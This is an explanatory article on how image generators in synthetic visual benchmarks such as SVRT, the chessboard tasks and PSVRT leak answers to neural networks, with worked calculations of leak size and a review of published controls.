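# Shortcut learning in synthetic visual benchmarks: how image-generation procedures can leak the answer to a network

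## How a picture generator can give away the answer

In a synthetic visual benchmark, a computer program draws the pictures and supplies the correct answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to test whether a neural network can learn a visual rule from examples, such as that two shapes are identical or that one shape lies inside another. A high score is evidence that the network has learned the rule. The evidence is weaker if the program has introduced some other difference between pictures that obey the rule and pictures that don't, because a network may reach the same score from that difference alone.

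The *generator* is the program that draws the pictures and assigns the answers. The *intended rule* is the property the designers want the network to use. A *cue* is any measurable feature of a picture that helps predict the answer, such as the position of a shape or the number of white pixels. A *leak* is a cue, other than the intended rule, that the generator has tied to the answer. A network takes a *shortcut* when it relies on a strategy that works on the benchmark's pictures but fails on pictures without the leak. A leak exists in the pictures whether or not a particular network uses it.

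Machine-learning researchers use the similar word "leakage" more broadly. For example, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news collection, treats duplicate records shared by the training and test data as a recognised case. A leak in the sense used here can occur even when every test picture is new.

### Why researchers draw their own pictures

Photographs contain associations that nobody chose. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network that detects grass will label most cow photographs correctly. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fail to recognize a cow at the beach. Early collections of questions about images had a related weakness, because models could do well by relying on the wording of the questions and the most common answers. According to *StateSight* (2026), a recent benchmark of spatial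 reasoning, CLEVR addressed this with computer-generated scenes and controlled question templates, so generated pictures were partly a remedy for shortcuts.

Synthetic benchmarks also have practical advantages. Medeiros (2026), who built *TACIT Benchmark* from ten kinds of visual puzzle, lists unlimited scale, adjustable difficulty, exact reproducibility and known answers. The generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its "random" choices, so anyone who runs it with the same seed and settings gets the same 6,000 puzzles. The designer can make the mazes harder by enlarging the grid or adding layers.

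However, the designer controls only the listed settings, and a picture has many other properties. One TACIT task is to tell whether a drawing shows a true knot or only a tangled loop that can be loosened into a circle. Medeiros makes the tangled loops by inserting small twists into a circular path, and makes the true knots from a separate family of mathematical curves. Because each class has its own drawing routine, any visible pattern that either routine tends to produce, such as a particular outline or spacing of the crossings, could leak the answer. The generator's code establishes that the answers are correct, but experiments are needed to find out whether such a pattern exists and whether networks pick it up.

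### Training and testing a network

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional network receives the picture as a grid of brightness values. Its first layer holds a set of filters, each a small square of weights. The network slides each filter over the picture, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the picture resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers do the same with these grids, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. In a common design, a pooling step averages each of the final grids down to one number, and a last layer converts those numbers into a score for each class. A fully connected network has no sliding filters, and each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel.

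Training begins with random weights. The network processes a batch of pictures, a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the correct answers, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. This happens hundreds or thousands of times. The loss depends only on the answers, not on whether the network used the intended rule, so two strategies that give the same answers on the training pictures have the same loss.

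For the test, the researcher freezes the network's weights and runs the generator again to get new pictures. This guards against memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training pictures would do badly on new ones. But the generator puts the same leak into the test pictures, so a strategy that relies on the leak still works.

A benchmark's questions and answers can leak information by the same mechanism as generated pictures, and the effect can be large. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied VSI-Bench, which asks template-based questions about the layout of rooms in videos. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 further questions, made with the same templates from other scenes, and its benchmark score rose by 20.4 points. When they withheld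 the video at test time, the score still rose by 18.8 points. The model had never seen the test questions, but the extra training data had the same regularities. Brown and colleagues note that a test set may also have accidental quirks of its own, which separate data from the same source would not reveal.

### Stars and moons

In a deliberately simple example, Geirhos and colleagues generated pictures of 200 by 200 pixels, each containing one white star or moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on 2,000 pictures of each shape, and it reached 100% accuracy. It also easily classified new pictures from the same generator.

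At least three strategies would produce that result. A network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. To separate position from the other two cues, Geirhos and colleagues made 2,000 test pictures in which either shape could appear anywhere. Accuracy fell to 51.0%, about what random guessing would give, because the network had relied on position and learned nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

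A *control* is an altered version of a test, made to show which cue a network uses. Controls are much older than neural networks. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent skill vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour.

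A control tests only the cue it alters. In the stars-and-moons experiment, Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which scored 100% both in training and with the positions randomised. This network therefore did not depend on position, but it may not have learned shape either. The moons in the altered pictures were still smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would still have given perfect answers. Ruling out pixel counting would take a further control with randomised sizes.

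Convolution makes position harder for a network to use, but not impossible. A footnote in the paper states that a convolutional network "would be prevented from taking this shortcut by design", because it applies the same filters everywhere and then averages over all positions, which ought to erase location. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption by placing a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and training a convolutional network to name the cell, with the pooled averages as its only output. The network was right 100% of the time, even on a seven-by-seven grid. Different filters had come to respond in different regions, so the list of averages still encoded the location. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), by the same group, traces much of this to the border of zeros that many networks add around a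 picture, which gives the filters a reference point for position. Cues other than position can also leak the answer. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) deliberately tied a texture to each shape, and a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on matching pictures and 5.6% on conflicting ones.

### Measuring a leak

How much can a single cue give away? Suppose the two classes are equally common and a guesser sees only the cue. The guesser has to choose a set of cue values for which to answer "class A", and answers "class B" for everything else. If the cue falls in that set more often in class A than in class B, the guesser beats chance, and the wider the gap between those two frequencies, the better the guesses. The widest gap that any choice of set can achieve is the *total variation distance* between the cue's distributions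 in the two classes. It is 0 when the cue behaves identically in both classes and 1 when the classes never share a value. Writing d for this distance,

best accuracy from the cue alone = 1/2 + d/2.

Let a be the fraction of class A pictures whose cue falls in the chosen set, and b the fraction of class B pictures. The guesser is right on a of class A and on 1 − b of class B, and the average of the two is 1/2 + (a − b)/2. The best set consists of the values that are more probable in class A than in class B. For that set a − b equals d, so the guesser's accuracy is 1/2 + d/2. *Lecture 11*, from a course on randomised algorithms, presents the same result as a game in which Alice tosses a hidden coin, draws a number from one of two distributions depending on the outcome, and shows it to Bob, who guesses how the coin fell. The notes also include the fact that no further processing of the number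 can increase the distance between the distributions, so even an elaborate network cannot use the cue to exceed this limit.

In the stars-and-moons pictures, the cue "which quarter of the canvas" has a distance of 1, and the formula gives 100%. Half of the stars and half of the moons are on the left, so the cue "left or right" has a distance of 0. The same is true of "top or bottom". Together, however, these two cues identify the quarter, and therefore the shape, so an audit that checks one cue at a time can pass a generator that gives the answer away completely.

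The formula also leaves out how easily a network can extract a cue, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call the cue's availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They call its reliability predictivity. They found that networks can favour a more available cue over a more predictive one, such as the colour of a large object over the more reliable colour of a small one. A network's construction may therefore give reason to expect a preference even between cues that both solve the training set. This complicates a remark in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the 2020 paper, that there is "no reason to expect" a preference between position and shape because both solve the training set.

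### Two dots on a strip

The stars and moons gave away the answer because someone wrote that leak into the generator. A generator can also leak the answer when all its instructions concern the intended rule, as a small calculation shows.

For example, a generator might draw two dots on a strip of length 1, at least 1/2 apart in class A and closer together in class B. It chooses the class by coin toss, then places both dots at random, trying again until the pair fits the class. In class A, a dot in the middle of the strip leaves almost no room for a partner at least 1/2 away, while a dot at the left end can have its partner anywhere in the right half. Class A dots therefore tend to lie towards the ends, even though the procedure has no rule for where an individual dot should go.

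Suppose a guesser sees only one dot of the pair, picked at random. That dot falls in one of the two outer quarters of the strip 75% of the time in class A and about 41.7% of the time in class B. The outer quarters are exactly the region where class A is the likelier source, so the difference between these figures, one third, is the total variation distance. The guesser can therefore classify the pair by the distance between its dots with up to two-thirds accuracy (1/2 + 1/6), compared with one half by chance, without seeing the second dot.

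Constraining how the parts of a picture relate to each other also changes the statistics of the individual parts. For example, a shape that must fit inside another has to be the smaller of the two, and shapes that must not overlap tend to end up nearer the edges of the picture.

Knowing roughly where both dots are reveals even more about the answer. Class A dots are at least 1/2 apart, so they must lie in different halves of the strip, but only a third of class B pairs do. A guesser who answers "class A" whenever each half contains one dot is right on all of class A and two thirds of class B, or five times in six overall, without measuring any distance. A network that scored 80% on this task might have learned only this rule. A score of 95% would rule out this cue as the whole explanation, but not a finer combination of cues.

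An obvious repair is to equalise the positions of single dots. The generator could take two class A strips and regroup their dots, putting the two left-hand dots on one new strip and the two right-hand dots on another. Both new strips belong to class B, since dots in the same half are less than 1/2 apart. A randomly chosen dot now has exactly the same distribution in either class, which removes the single-dot leak. But the two dots now share a half in every class B strip and in no class A strip, so the half-counting strategy is right every time, up from five times in six.

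## Shape puzzles solved without comparing shapes, 2011 to 2016

Published benchmarks have also equalised one statistic while others still differed. Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems about randomly drawn shapes. They tried to equalise the average number of black pixels in the two classes of each problem, so that a program could not sort the pictures by darkness. By their own account, many other "tells" remained. Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater (2016), in *25 years of CNNs*, found that convolutional networks scored well on a few SVRT problems that seemed to require comparing shapes, although the same networks could barely tell whether two shapes were identical.

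### The 23 problems

Each problem has two classes of black-and-white pictures, 128 pixels on a side, showing two to six closed outlines. The classes differ in how the shapes relate to each other. In problem 1 the two shapes are identical in one class and different in the other. This is the basic *same-different task*, deciding whether two shapes or patterns in a picture are identical. In problem 4 a small shape lies inside or outside a large one, and in problem 14 three shapes either line up or do not. In harder versions of the comparison, the second shape may be a resized copy of the first (problem 19), a mirror image (problem 20), or a resized and rotated copy (problem 21).

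Fleuret and colleagues wanted to measure how far machines lagged behind people in reasoning about the arrangement of parts, so they left texture, shading, noise and recognisable objects out of the images. Because the shapes are random, people also lose some of the advantage they get from a lifetime of looking at everyday objects.

The generator draws each shape as a random contour around a central point and keeps at least one pixel between any two contours, according to Lu, Lowe and colleagues (2019) in *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations*. For identical shapes, it draws one contour, copies it pixel by pixel, and resizes or rotates the copy if the rule requires it, according to *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, a 2021 review by the group behind the 2016 experiments. For different shapes, it runs the random procedure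 again. The public code, *svrt.git*, has a separate source file for each problem, so a leak in one problem need not occur in another, and an audit has to check each one separately.

Fleuret and colleagues state that no property of an individual shape, such as its appearance or position, separates the classes. Even if that is true, the shapes taken together could still reveal the class, as the dots on a strip did. Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that random generation prevents the use of low-level cues, but the 2011 results contradict this.

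### How people did

Twenty young adults at Johns Hopkins University attempted all 23 problems. A participant saw one picture at a time, assigned it to a class and then learned the correct answer. Earlier pictures stayed on the screen, sorted by class. An attempt counted as a success after seven correct answers in a row, and as a failure after 35 pictures without such a run. Participants succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts, and on average they needed about six pictures to find the rule.

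Four problems were much harder than the rest. Twelve of the 20 participants failed problem 6, nine failed problem 16, nine failed problem 17 and seven failed problem 21. Problems 6 and 17 combine identical shapes with equal distances, and problem 16 is about mirror images.

The success criterion, seven correct answers in a row within 35 pictures, is more lenient than it looks. Lu and colleagues calculate that random guessing would meet it about 11% of the time. By the same method, a strategy that is right on 86% of pictures would meet it about 97% of the time. A participant could therefore pass by using a shortcut, without finding the intended rule.

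### Boosting with simple measurements

The best machine method of 2011 had no component for finding or comparing shapes. It first computed many measurements of each picture, which Fleuret and colleagues arranged in three groups. Group 1 was the number of black pixels in each of many rectangular regions. Group 2 added statistics about edges, the places where black meets white. Group 3 added spectral measurements, which describe a picture as a sum of regular wave patterns and record the strength of each.

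A learning method called boosting then combined 1,000 simple classifiers. Each compares one measurement with a threshold and votes for a class, and training sets the thresholds and the weights of the votes. The method did no better than chance on any problem with ten training pictures, but with 10,000 pictures and all the measurements, its error was below 10% on 11 of the 23 problems.

The scores for the different groups of measurements, all after 10,000 training pictures, indicate what sort of information each problem calls for:

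| Problem | Property of class 1 | Pixel counts | With edge statistics | With spectral measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two identical shapes | 57.3% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| 22 | Three identical shapes in a row | 64.3% | 83.0% | 96.9% |
| 19 | Identical apart from size | 50.8% | 60.3% | 61.3% |
| 20 | Mirror images | 57.9% | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| 21 | Identical apart from size and rotation | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.4% |
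| 6 | Two identical pairs, equal distances | 77.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| 8 | Small copy inside the large shape | 89.7% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| 17 | Three identical shapes equally far from a fourth | 71.1% | 70.5% | 66.9% |

On problem 1, boosting went from little better than chance to 98% without ever isolating the two shapes. A short calculation shows how spectral measurements can make this possible. Take one wave pattern and let S be the strength with which a single shape contributes to it. An exact copy of the shape contributes with the same strength, but shifted by a phase φ that depends on the distance between the two shapes along the wave. The combined power is

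2S²(1 + cos φ).

The two contributions cancel whenever the copy is half a wavelength out of step. Across all the wave patterns, these cancellations form evenly spaced dark stripes, whatever the shape. Two different shapes usually contribute with different strengths, so they do not cancel in this regular way.

The cancellation works only if the copy is exact, with the same orientation and size. That fits the table, where boosting is nearly perfect on problems 1 and 22 but gets only 61% when the copy is resized and 50% when it is resized and rotated. In contrast, 19 of the 20 people solved problem 19, in which the copy is resized. Boosting seems to have learned to detect a repeated pattern, which is narrower than what people mean by "the same shape".

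Detecting the stripes is a limited way of comparing shapes. The stripes are a mathematical consequence of copying, not an accident of SVRT's drawing code, so they would appear in pictures from any other program that places two exact copies side by side. Still, the result shows that 98% on problem 1 is no evidence of a general ability to compare shapes. The score also depends heavily on the learning method. A support vector machine, which classifies a picture by its similarity to training pictures, reached only 60% on problem 1 with the same kinds of measurements. Fleuret and colleagues suggest that its use of a random, unfiltered sample of the measurements may be part of the reason.

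### A difference in spread

Boosting reached 87% on problem 1 using edge statistics alone, and the stripes do not explain this result. A leak that remains when the designers equalise averages may explain it.

Some quantities add up over the shapes in a picture, such as the number of black pixels or horizontal edges. If a randomly drawn shape contributes m on average, with variance v (the average squared distance from the mean), then two shapes drawn independently contribute 2m on average, with variance 2v. Two copies of one shape also contribute 2m on average, but with variance 4v, because the copy deviates from the mean by the same amount and in the same direction as the original. Pictures with identical shapes therefore have unusually high or low totals more often than pictures with independently drawn shapes.

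A guesser could answer "identical" whenever the total is far from average. If the totals follow a bell curve, the total variation distance between the classes is about 0.17, so the best accuracy from one total is about 58%. Combining several totals that vary separately, such as the amounts of edge in different directions, would allow higher accuracy. This may be how the edge statistics helped, though Fleuret and colleagues did not test it. A designer could remove the leak by pairing different shapes that have the same outline length and the same mixture of edge directions, but those shapes would have to resemble each other much more than SVRT's do.

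### The spread of the pixels in problem 8

Fleuret and colleagues identified one specific cue, in problem 8. In class 1, a small shape lies inside a larger copy of itself. In class 2, the small shape is either outside the large one or inside it but different in shape. When the small shape is outside, the black pixels spread over a wider area. They classified the pictures with 9% error using only a single threshold on the variance of the pixels' positions.

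That is 91% accuracy from one number, compared with 90% for boosting with all its measurements on the same problem. All 20 human participants solved problem 8, but a person who judged only how spread out the marks were would almost certainly also have given seven correct answers in a row.

Fleuret and colleagues add that the same trick works on several other problems, and that similar cues can reveal symmetry about the centre line. They interpret these cues as small statistical differences that let a program detect a geometric property indirectly. This description fits problem 8 well, because the pixels are more spread out when the small shape is outside, and being outside is part of the intended rule. The threshold does not test the other part of the rule, whether the shapes are identical.

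### Two convolutional networks on the same problems

To find out how much convolutional networks had improved in 25 years, Stabinger and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from 1989, with GoogLeNet, a much larger one from 2014 that had done very well at recognising objects in photographs. Using the SVRT generator, they made 20,000 training pictures and 10,000 new test pictures for each class of each problem. The pictures were 64 pixels on a side for LeNet and 224 for GoogLeNet. They trained a separate copy of each network on each problem. According to the 2021 review, they had first trained GoogLeNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

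They left out problems 3, 11 and 13 because they could not generate pictures of the right size for them. They classed eight of the remaining 20 problems as being about position, size or grouping, and 12 as requiring a comparison of shapes. LeNet averaged 95% accuracy on those eight, and GoogLeNet was almost perfect. GoogLeNet needed about 4,000 pictures to reach 99% on most of the eight and 40,000 on two, whereas people often needed only two pictures.

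Both networks did very badly on most of the comparison problems. GoogLeNet scored 50% or 51% on nine of the 12, and LeNet scored between 51% and 59% on eight. On problem 1, LeNet reached 57% and GoogLeNet 50%.

LeNet's score of 57% is better than chance, although Stabinger and colleagues describe such scores as not significantly above it. With 20,000 test pictures, random guessing would score within about one percentage point of 50% nearly every time. LeNet may have used nothing more than the difference in spread described above, which would allow about 58% from a single total. GoogLeNet failed more completely, but later networks scored above 90% on all 23 problems, so its result applies only to one network trained in one way.

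Results on four problems stood out. GoogLeNet scored 86% on problem 6, 91% on problem 8 and 95% on problem 17, while LeNet scored 76%, 94% and 75%. On problem 16, LeNet scored 98% and GoogLeNet 50%. More people had failed problems 6, 16 and 17 than any others. To put people and networks on one scale, Stabinger and colleagues counted a person who solved a problem as 100% accurate and a person who failed as 50% accurate. On that scale, GoogLeNet beat people by 86% to 70% on problem 6 and by 95% to 78% on problem 17, although it could not do the simple comparison in problem 1.

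### Removing the differences between shapes

Stabinger and colleagues suspected that the drawing procedure had left an unintended pattern in problems 6, 8 and 17. As a control, they regenerated all three problems so that every picture in both classes contained only identical shapes, and comparing shapes could no longer help. They expected the modified problems to be unsolvable unless the pictures contained such a pattern. They then trained and tested both networks on the new pictures.

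| Problem | LeNet, original | LeNet, all shapes identical | GoogLeNet, original | GoogLeNet, all shapes identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76% | 75% | 86% | 85% |
| 8 | 94% | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| 17 | 75% | 77% | 95% | 93% |

No score changed by more than two percentage points. Stabinger and colleagues concluded that the networks were exploiting side effects of how the pictures were generated and that comparing shapes did not contribute to the result.

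The control shows directly that other information in the pictures is enough for these scores. But because the researchers retrained the networks, it is only indirect evidence that the original networks used that information. They could have tested this by running the original networks on the new pictures without further training, as Geirhos and colleagues did with their stars and moons. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the networks had compared shapes in the original problems and then learned a different strategy with almost exactly the same accuracy. The networks' poor results on problem 1 make that even less likely.

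The 2011 results had already suggested the same conclusion. Spectral measurements raised boosting's score on problem 1 from 87% to 98%, which suggests that they are good at detecting copies. They did not help on problems 6, 8 and 17, where pixel counts alone did about as well as the full set of measurements.

Comparing shapes therefore appears to be unnecessary for these scores, but the control does not establish that the networks relied on a "side effect" of the drawing.

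### Equal distances without matching shapes

In problem 6, each picture has two pairs of identical shapes. In class 1, the shapes in one pair are as far apart as the shapes in the other. To apply the rule, a person first finds the pairs and then compares the two distances.

A network could skip the first step by checking every possible pairing for equal distances, since four shapes can form two pairs in only three ways. At least one pairing will always pass in class 1, even if all four shapes look the same, but in class 2 a pairing will pass only by coincidence. The modified problem can therefore be solved in theory after all, using only positions that the intended rule also requires.

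A network could match GoogLeNet's score on the original problem with fairly rough measurements of distance. Suppose that in class 2 the correct pairing always looks unequal, but each of the two other pairings has a 15% chance of looking equal. The network would then be right on all of class 1 and on 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of class 2. Its overall accuracy would be 86%, the same as GoogLeNet's, but this does not prove that GoogLeNet worked this way.

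Problem 17 has the same weakness. In the 2011 description, three of the four shapes are identical, and in class 1 all three are equally far from the odd one. A network can recognize class 1 without identifying the odd shape if it can detect that some shape is equally far from the other three. Stabinger and colleagues describe a different rule, in which the three identical shapes are equally far from each other. Three shapes can be equally far from a fourth without meeting that condition. Under either description, the regular spacing would remain even if all four shapes were identical.

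Problem 12 depends on whether two small shapes are closer to each other than to a large one. LeNet scored 97% on it and GoogLeNet 100%, which is independent evidence that the networks could compare distances. Lu and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the good results on the harder comparison problems. A rule about where identical shapes may go can make the whole picture more regular, and a network may detect that regularity without identifying which shapes are identical.

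A designer could not remove this cue by improving the drawing routine, because the equal distances are part of the rule. That would work only if the cue were an accident of the drawing, such as a slight difference in line thickness.

A better repair for problem 6 is to use the same positions in both classes. The generator could choose four positions, A, B, C and D, so that the distance from A to B equals the distance from C to D, but the distance from A to C differs from the distance from B to D. In class 1 it would put one pair of identical shapes at A and B and the other at C and D. In class 2 it would put one pair at A and C and the other at B and D. A network could not infer the class from the positions alone and would have to find out which shapes match. For problem 17, the generator could similarly keep all four positions and move the odd shape from the centre to one of the outer positions.

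Either repair would remove the strategy that the 2016 control left available, but a network still might not learn a general notion of sameness, since it could match shapes by a rough feature such as size.

### What nesting could earn in problem 8

Problem 8 needs a separate calculation. A network that ignores whether the shapes match could answer "class 1" whenever the small shape is inside the large one. It would be right on every class 1 picture. It would be wrong on the class 2 pictures that show a small shape inside a different large shape. If q is the share of class 2 that those pictures make up, then

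accuracy from nesting alone = 1 − q/2.

If half of class 2 is of this kind (q = 50%), a classifier that uses only nesting would score 75%. It would match GoogLeNet's 91% if q were 18%, and LeNet's 94% if q were 12%. Neither Fleuret and colleagues nor Stabinger and colleagues give the value of q, so we can't tell from the published scores alone whether nesting is the whole explanation.

The threshold on pixel positions classified 91% of the pictures correctly. Its most obvious source of information is whether the small shape is inside or outside. If that is all it detects, q can be at most about 18%. If q is larger, the spread of the pixels must also help to separate matching from non-matching nested shapes. That would be a true drawing accident, perhaps because the generator draws the two kinds of nested picture at different sizes.

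The control is also ambiguous, because it is unclear whether Stabinger and colleagues kept the nested pictures in class 2 when they made all the shapes identical. If they did, those pictures should have looked like class 1 pictures. A network relying on nesting would have kept misclassifying them and still scored 1 − q/2, which fits the nearly unchanged scores well. If they dropped the nested pictures from class 2, a network relying on nesting would have scored 100%, and the networks' actual scores of 90% and 95% would be harder to explain.

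The share q can be counted from the generator's output. If class 2 still included nested pairs and the networks scored above 1 − q/2 on the modified pictures, they must have found some difference that the rule does not mention. A score at or below 1 − q/2 would not require one.

The Innsbruck group seems to have reconsidered problem 8. The 2016 paper treats it as a comparison problem, so its high scores need explaining. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* lists it among the problems about position, and names only problems 6, 16 and 17 as exceptions to the networks' general weakness at comparison. This reclassification makes the networks' success on problem 8 less surprising, but the problem's rule still requires comparison to separate the two kinds of nested picture.

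### Redrawing problem 16 at another size

Stabinger and colleagues tested problem 16 in a different way. Each picture has six shapes, three on each side of the vertical centre line. In class 1 the shapes on one side are mirror images of those on the other, and in class 2 they are unmirrored copies. The positions are symmetrical in both classes, so a network cannot solve the problem from the arrangement alone.

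LeNet's 98% accuracy on 64-pixel pictures was surprising because GoogLeNet had reached 50% on 224-pixel pictures. Stabinger and colleagues suspected that drawing the shapes at such a small size had introduced a pattern that LeNet could use. To test this, they generated the pictures again at 128 pixels and trained LeNet on them. Its accuracy fell to 50%, as they had predicted.

A drawing accident at small sizes is plausible, because a shape only a few pixels wide loses much of its detail, and a mirrored shape could end up with slightly different pixels from a copied one. But enlarging the pictures also changed the task for LeNet. A filter of a fixed number of pixels covers half as much of the width of a 128-pixel picture as of a 64-pixel one, so each filter covers a smaller piece of each shape. LeNet might have detected mirror symmetry at 64 pixels and been unable to learn it at 128, in which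 case it would have reached its 98% by learning something close to the intended rule.

Two further tests could separate these explanations. One is to draw the pictures at 128 pixels, shrink them to 64 and train LeNet on the result. If it again scored about 98%, an accident of drawing directly at 64 pixels could not be the whole cause. The other is to enlarge the original 64-pixel pictures to 128 pixels by repeating each pixel, which keeps any pattern left by drawing at 64 pixels. If LeNet failed on these too, the size of the input would be enough to explain the failure. Repeated training runs would also help, since Stabinger and colleagues trained only one network per problem and a single run can fail by chance.

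The 2011 results are another reason for caution here. Boosting with spectral measurements made no errors on problem 16 after training on 1,000 pictures, each 128 pixels on a side. Fleuret and colleagues attribute this to the symmetry of the mirrored pictures, which the spectral measurements expose clearly. The larger pictures therefore still contained ample information about the answer, even though LeNet failed to learn from it.

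## Rebuilding the comparison task, 2017 to 2021

The accidental cues in SVRT led two research groups to build cleaner tests of comparison. Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez (2017), at Innsbruck, replaced the random outlines with realistic pictures of chessboards in *Evaluation of Deep Learning on an Abstract Image Classification Dataset*. Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), at Brown University, used small patches of black and white squares instead in *Not-So-CLEVR*, and called their version the parametric SVRT, or PSVRT. Both generators give the designer much tighter control than SVRT's does, but a network can still get most PSVRT pictures right by counting black squares.

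### Pawns on chessboards

Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez used a 3D modelling program to render boards with red pawns on random squares. In the identity task, the network must decide whether the pawns occupy the same squares on two boards. In the symmetry task, it must decide whether the pawns on a single board are symmetrical about a centre line. In images where the correct answer is no, one, five or ten pawns are out of place.

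Camera placement is a second way to adjust the difficulty. In the easiest version, the camera and the boards stay fixed. In the next, the camera shifts, so the boards appear in different parts of the picture. A third version, for the identity task only, puts the two boards at random positions. In the hardest version, the camera can be anywhere on a sphere around the boards, which changes both the viewing angle and the boards' apparent size.

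The researchers tested three convolutional networks developed for photographs, with 20,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures for each version. They ran the test after each of up to 120 passes through the training pictures and reported the best result. By their own simulation, random guessing would reach about 54% under this procedure, so scores in the low fifties are no sign of learning. These are some of the results for the identity task:

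| Camera and boards | Pawns out of place | AlexNet | VGG16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed | 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera shifts | 1 | 90% | 98% | 96% |
| Boards placed at random | 10 | 80% | 89% | 95% |
| Boards placed at random | 1 | 54% | 69% | 86% |
| Camera on a sphere | 10 | 54% | 64% | 55% |
| Camera on a sphere | 1 | 51% | 54% | 50% |

When only the camera shifts, each square on one board keeps roughly the same distance and direction from its counterpart on the other, so a network can learn one fixed set of comparisons. Random placement removes that regularity and the scores fall, although Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez think people would hardly find this version harder. No network solved the task with the camera on a sphere. The pictures VGG16 got right mostly showed the boards from above with little rotation.

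The symmetry task was easier. With the camera on a sphere and ten pawns out of place, the networks scored between 75% and 85%. The researchers point out that this task involves 64 squares instead of 128 and that the squares to be compared are closer together.

Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez chose random pawns because they expected no unwanted clues from them, but the symmetry task may still have a leak. A symmetrical board has equally many pawns on each side of the centre line. If the generator misplaces a pawn by moving it to a random empty square, the pawn crosses the line about half the time and makes the two counts unequal. A guesser who compares only these counts would be right on every symmetrical board and on half of the others, or 75% overall. With ten misplaced pawns, the figure would rise to about 90%. All the symmetry scores with the camera on a sphere are below these limits,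 so the networks may have only compared the two halves roughly. In the simpler versions they scored close to 100%, which this cue can't explain.

The identity task would not have this leak, because moving a pawn within a board leaves the number of pawns on that board unchanged.

### Starting with easy pictures

Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez trained each network on an easy version of the task first, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for the next, harder version. With randomly placed boards, GoogLeNet reached 86% after this preparation but stayed at chance without it.

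The network and the task were the same in both cases, so GoogLeNet could represent a good solution, but ordinary training did not find it. A network that stays at chance may therefore only need a better starting point.

Raising the difficulty gradually does not remove a leak, however. If the easy pictures contain a useful cue, the network may learn it and keep using it as long as the generator produces it. The versions with a single misplaced pawn are a partial safeguard, since a rough comparison that can detect ten differences may fail when there is only one.

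GoogLeNet's success was also surprising because the same network had been unable to tell whether two SVRT shapes were identical. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, the Innsbruck group's 2021 review, suggests two reasons for the success. One is the gradual training. The other is the chessboard, a regular, unchanging grid that is easy to detect and may help a network locate the pawns.

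The grid looks the same whether or not the pawns match, so it doesn't leak the answer, but it may make the intended rule easier to apply. A network only has to detect which of the 64 squares are occupied, whereas SVRT pictures have no marked positions. A high score on the chessboards is therefore weak evidence that a network can compare shapes in general. Rendering the same pawns on a plain surface would show how much the grid helps.

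### Two questions about the same picture

Kim and colleagues at Brown had a different complaint about SVRT. They trained nine convolutional networks on each of the 23 problems, with a million training pictures per problem, and also found that comparison problems were harder than problems about position. But they could not be sure that comparison was the cause. The problems differ in the number and arrangement of their shapes, so some may be hard because of their pictures rather than their rules. SVRT's way of drawing random curves also makes it difficult to measure how much the pictures vary.

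PSVRT addresses both complaints. Each picture contains two or more square patches on a blank background, and each patch is a random pattern of black and white squares. The designer can set the number and size of the patches and the size of the picture. Each picture can be used for two tasks. The same-different task is to determine whether at least two patches are identical, and the spatial task is to determine whether the patches lie side by side or one above the other. The generator chooses the two answers independently.

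Using the same pictures for both tasks ensures that neither is harder because its pictures are more complicated, but it does not make the tasks equal in other respects. A network can judge the direction from how far the marks spread horizontally and vertically, without using the patterns. Ricci described sameness to Quanta Magazine (2021) as "the simplest thing you can ask about an image" that does not depend on its features, but determining it may still require a complicated calculation.

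In most of the experiments, each picture had two patches, each a 4 by 4 grid of one-pixel squares. Kim and colleagues varied the picture size from 30 to 180 pixels. For each setting they trained ten copies of a convolutional network, starting from different random weights, on 20 million pictures each. Every picture was new, so they did not need a separate test set. They measured how easily a network learned by averaging its accuracy over all of training.

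In every run, the network started learning the spatial task at once, and its accuracy quickly approached 100%. On the same-different task, accuracy stayed at chance and then jumped, if it rose at all. With pictures larger than 60 pixels, it stayed at chance in more than half of the runs. In the runs that did succeed, average accuracy fell from about 95% to 80% as the pictures grew or the number of patches increased. Enlarging the patches made no clear difference. Larger networks were more accurate when they learned, but they more often failed to learn.

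### What the effect of picture size means

Kim and colleagues reasoned that a network that learns the rule should learn it about equally well at any picture size. In a shorter paper about the same experiments, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) proposed that the networks had instead learned "subtraction templates", filters with positive weights in one region and negative weights in another. If identical patches fall in the two regions, their contributions cancel.

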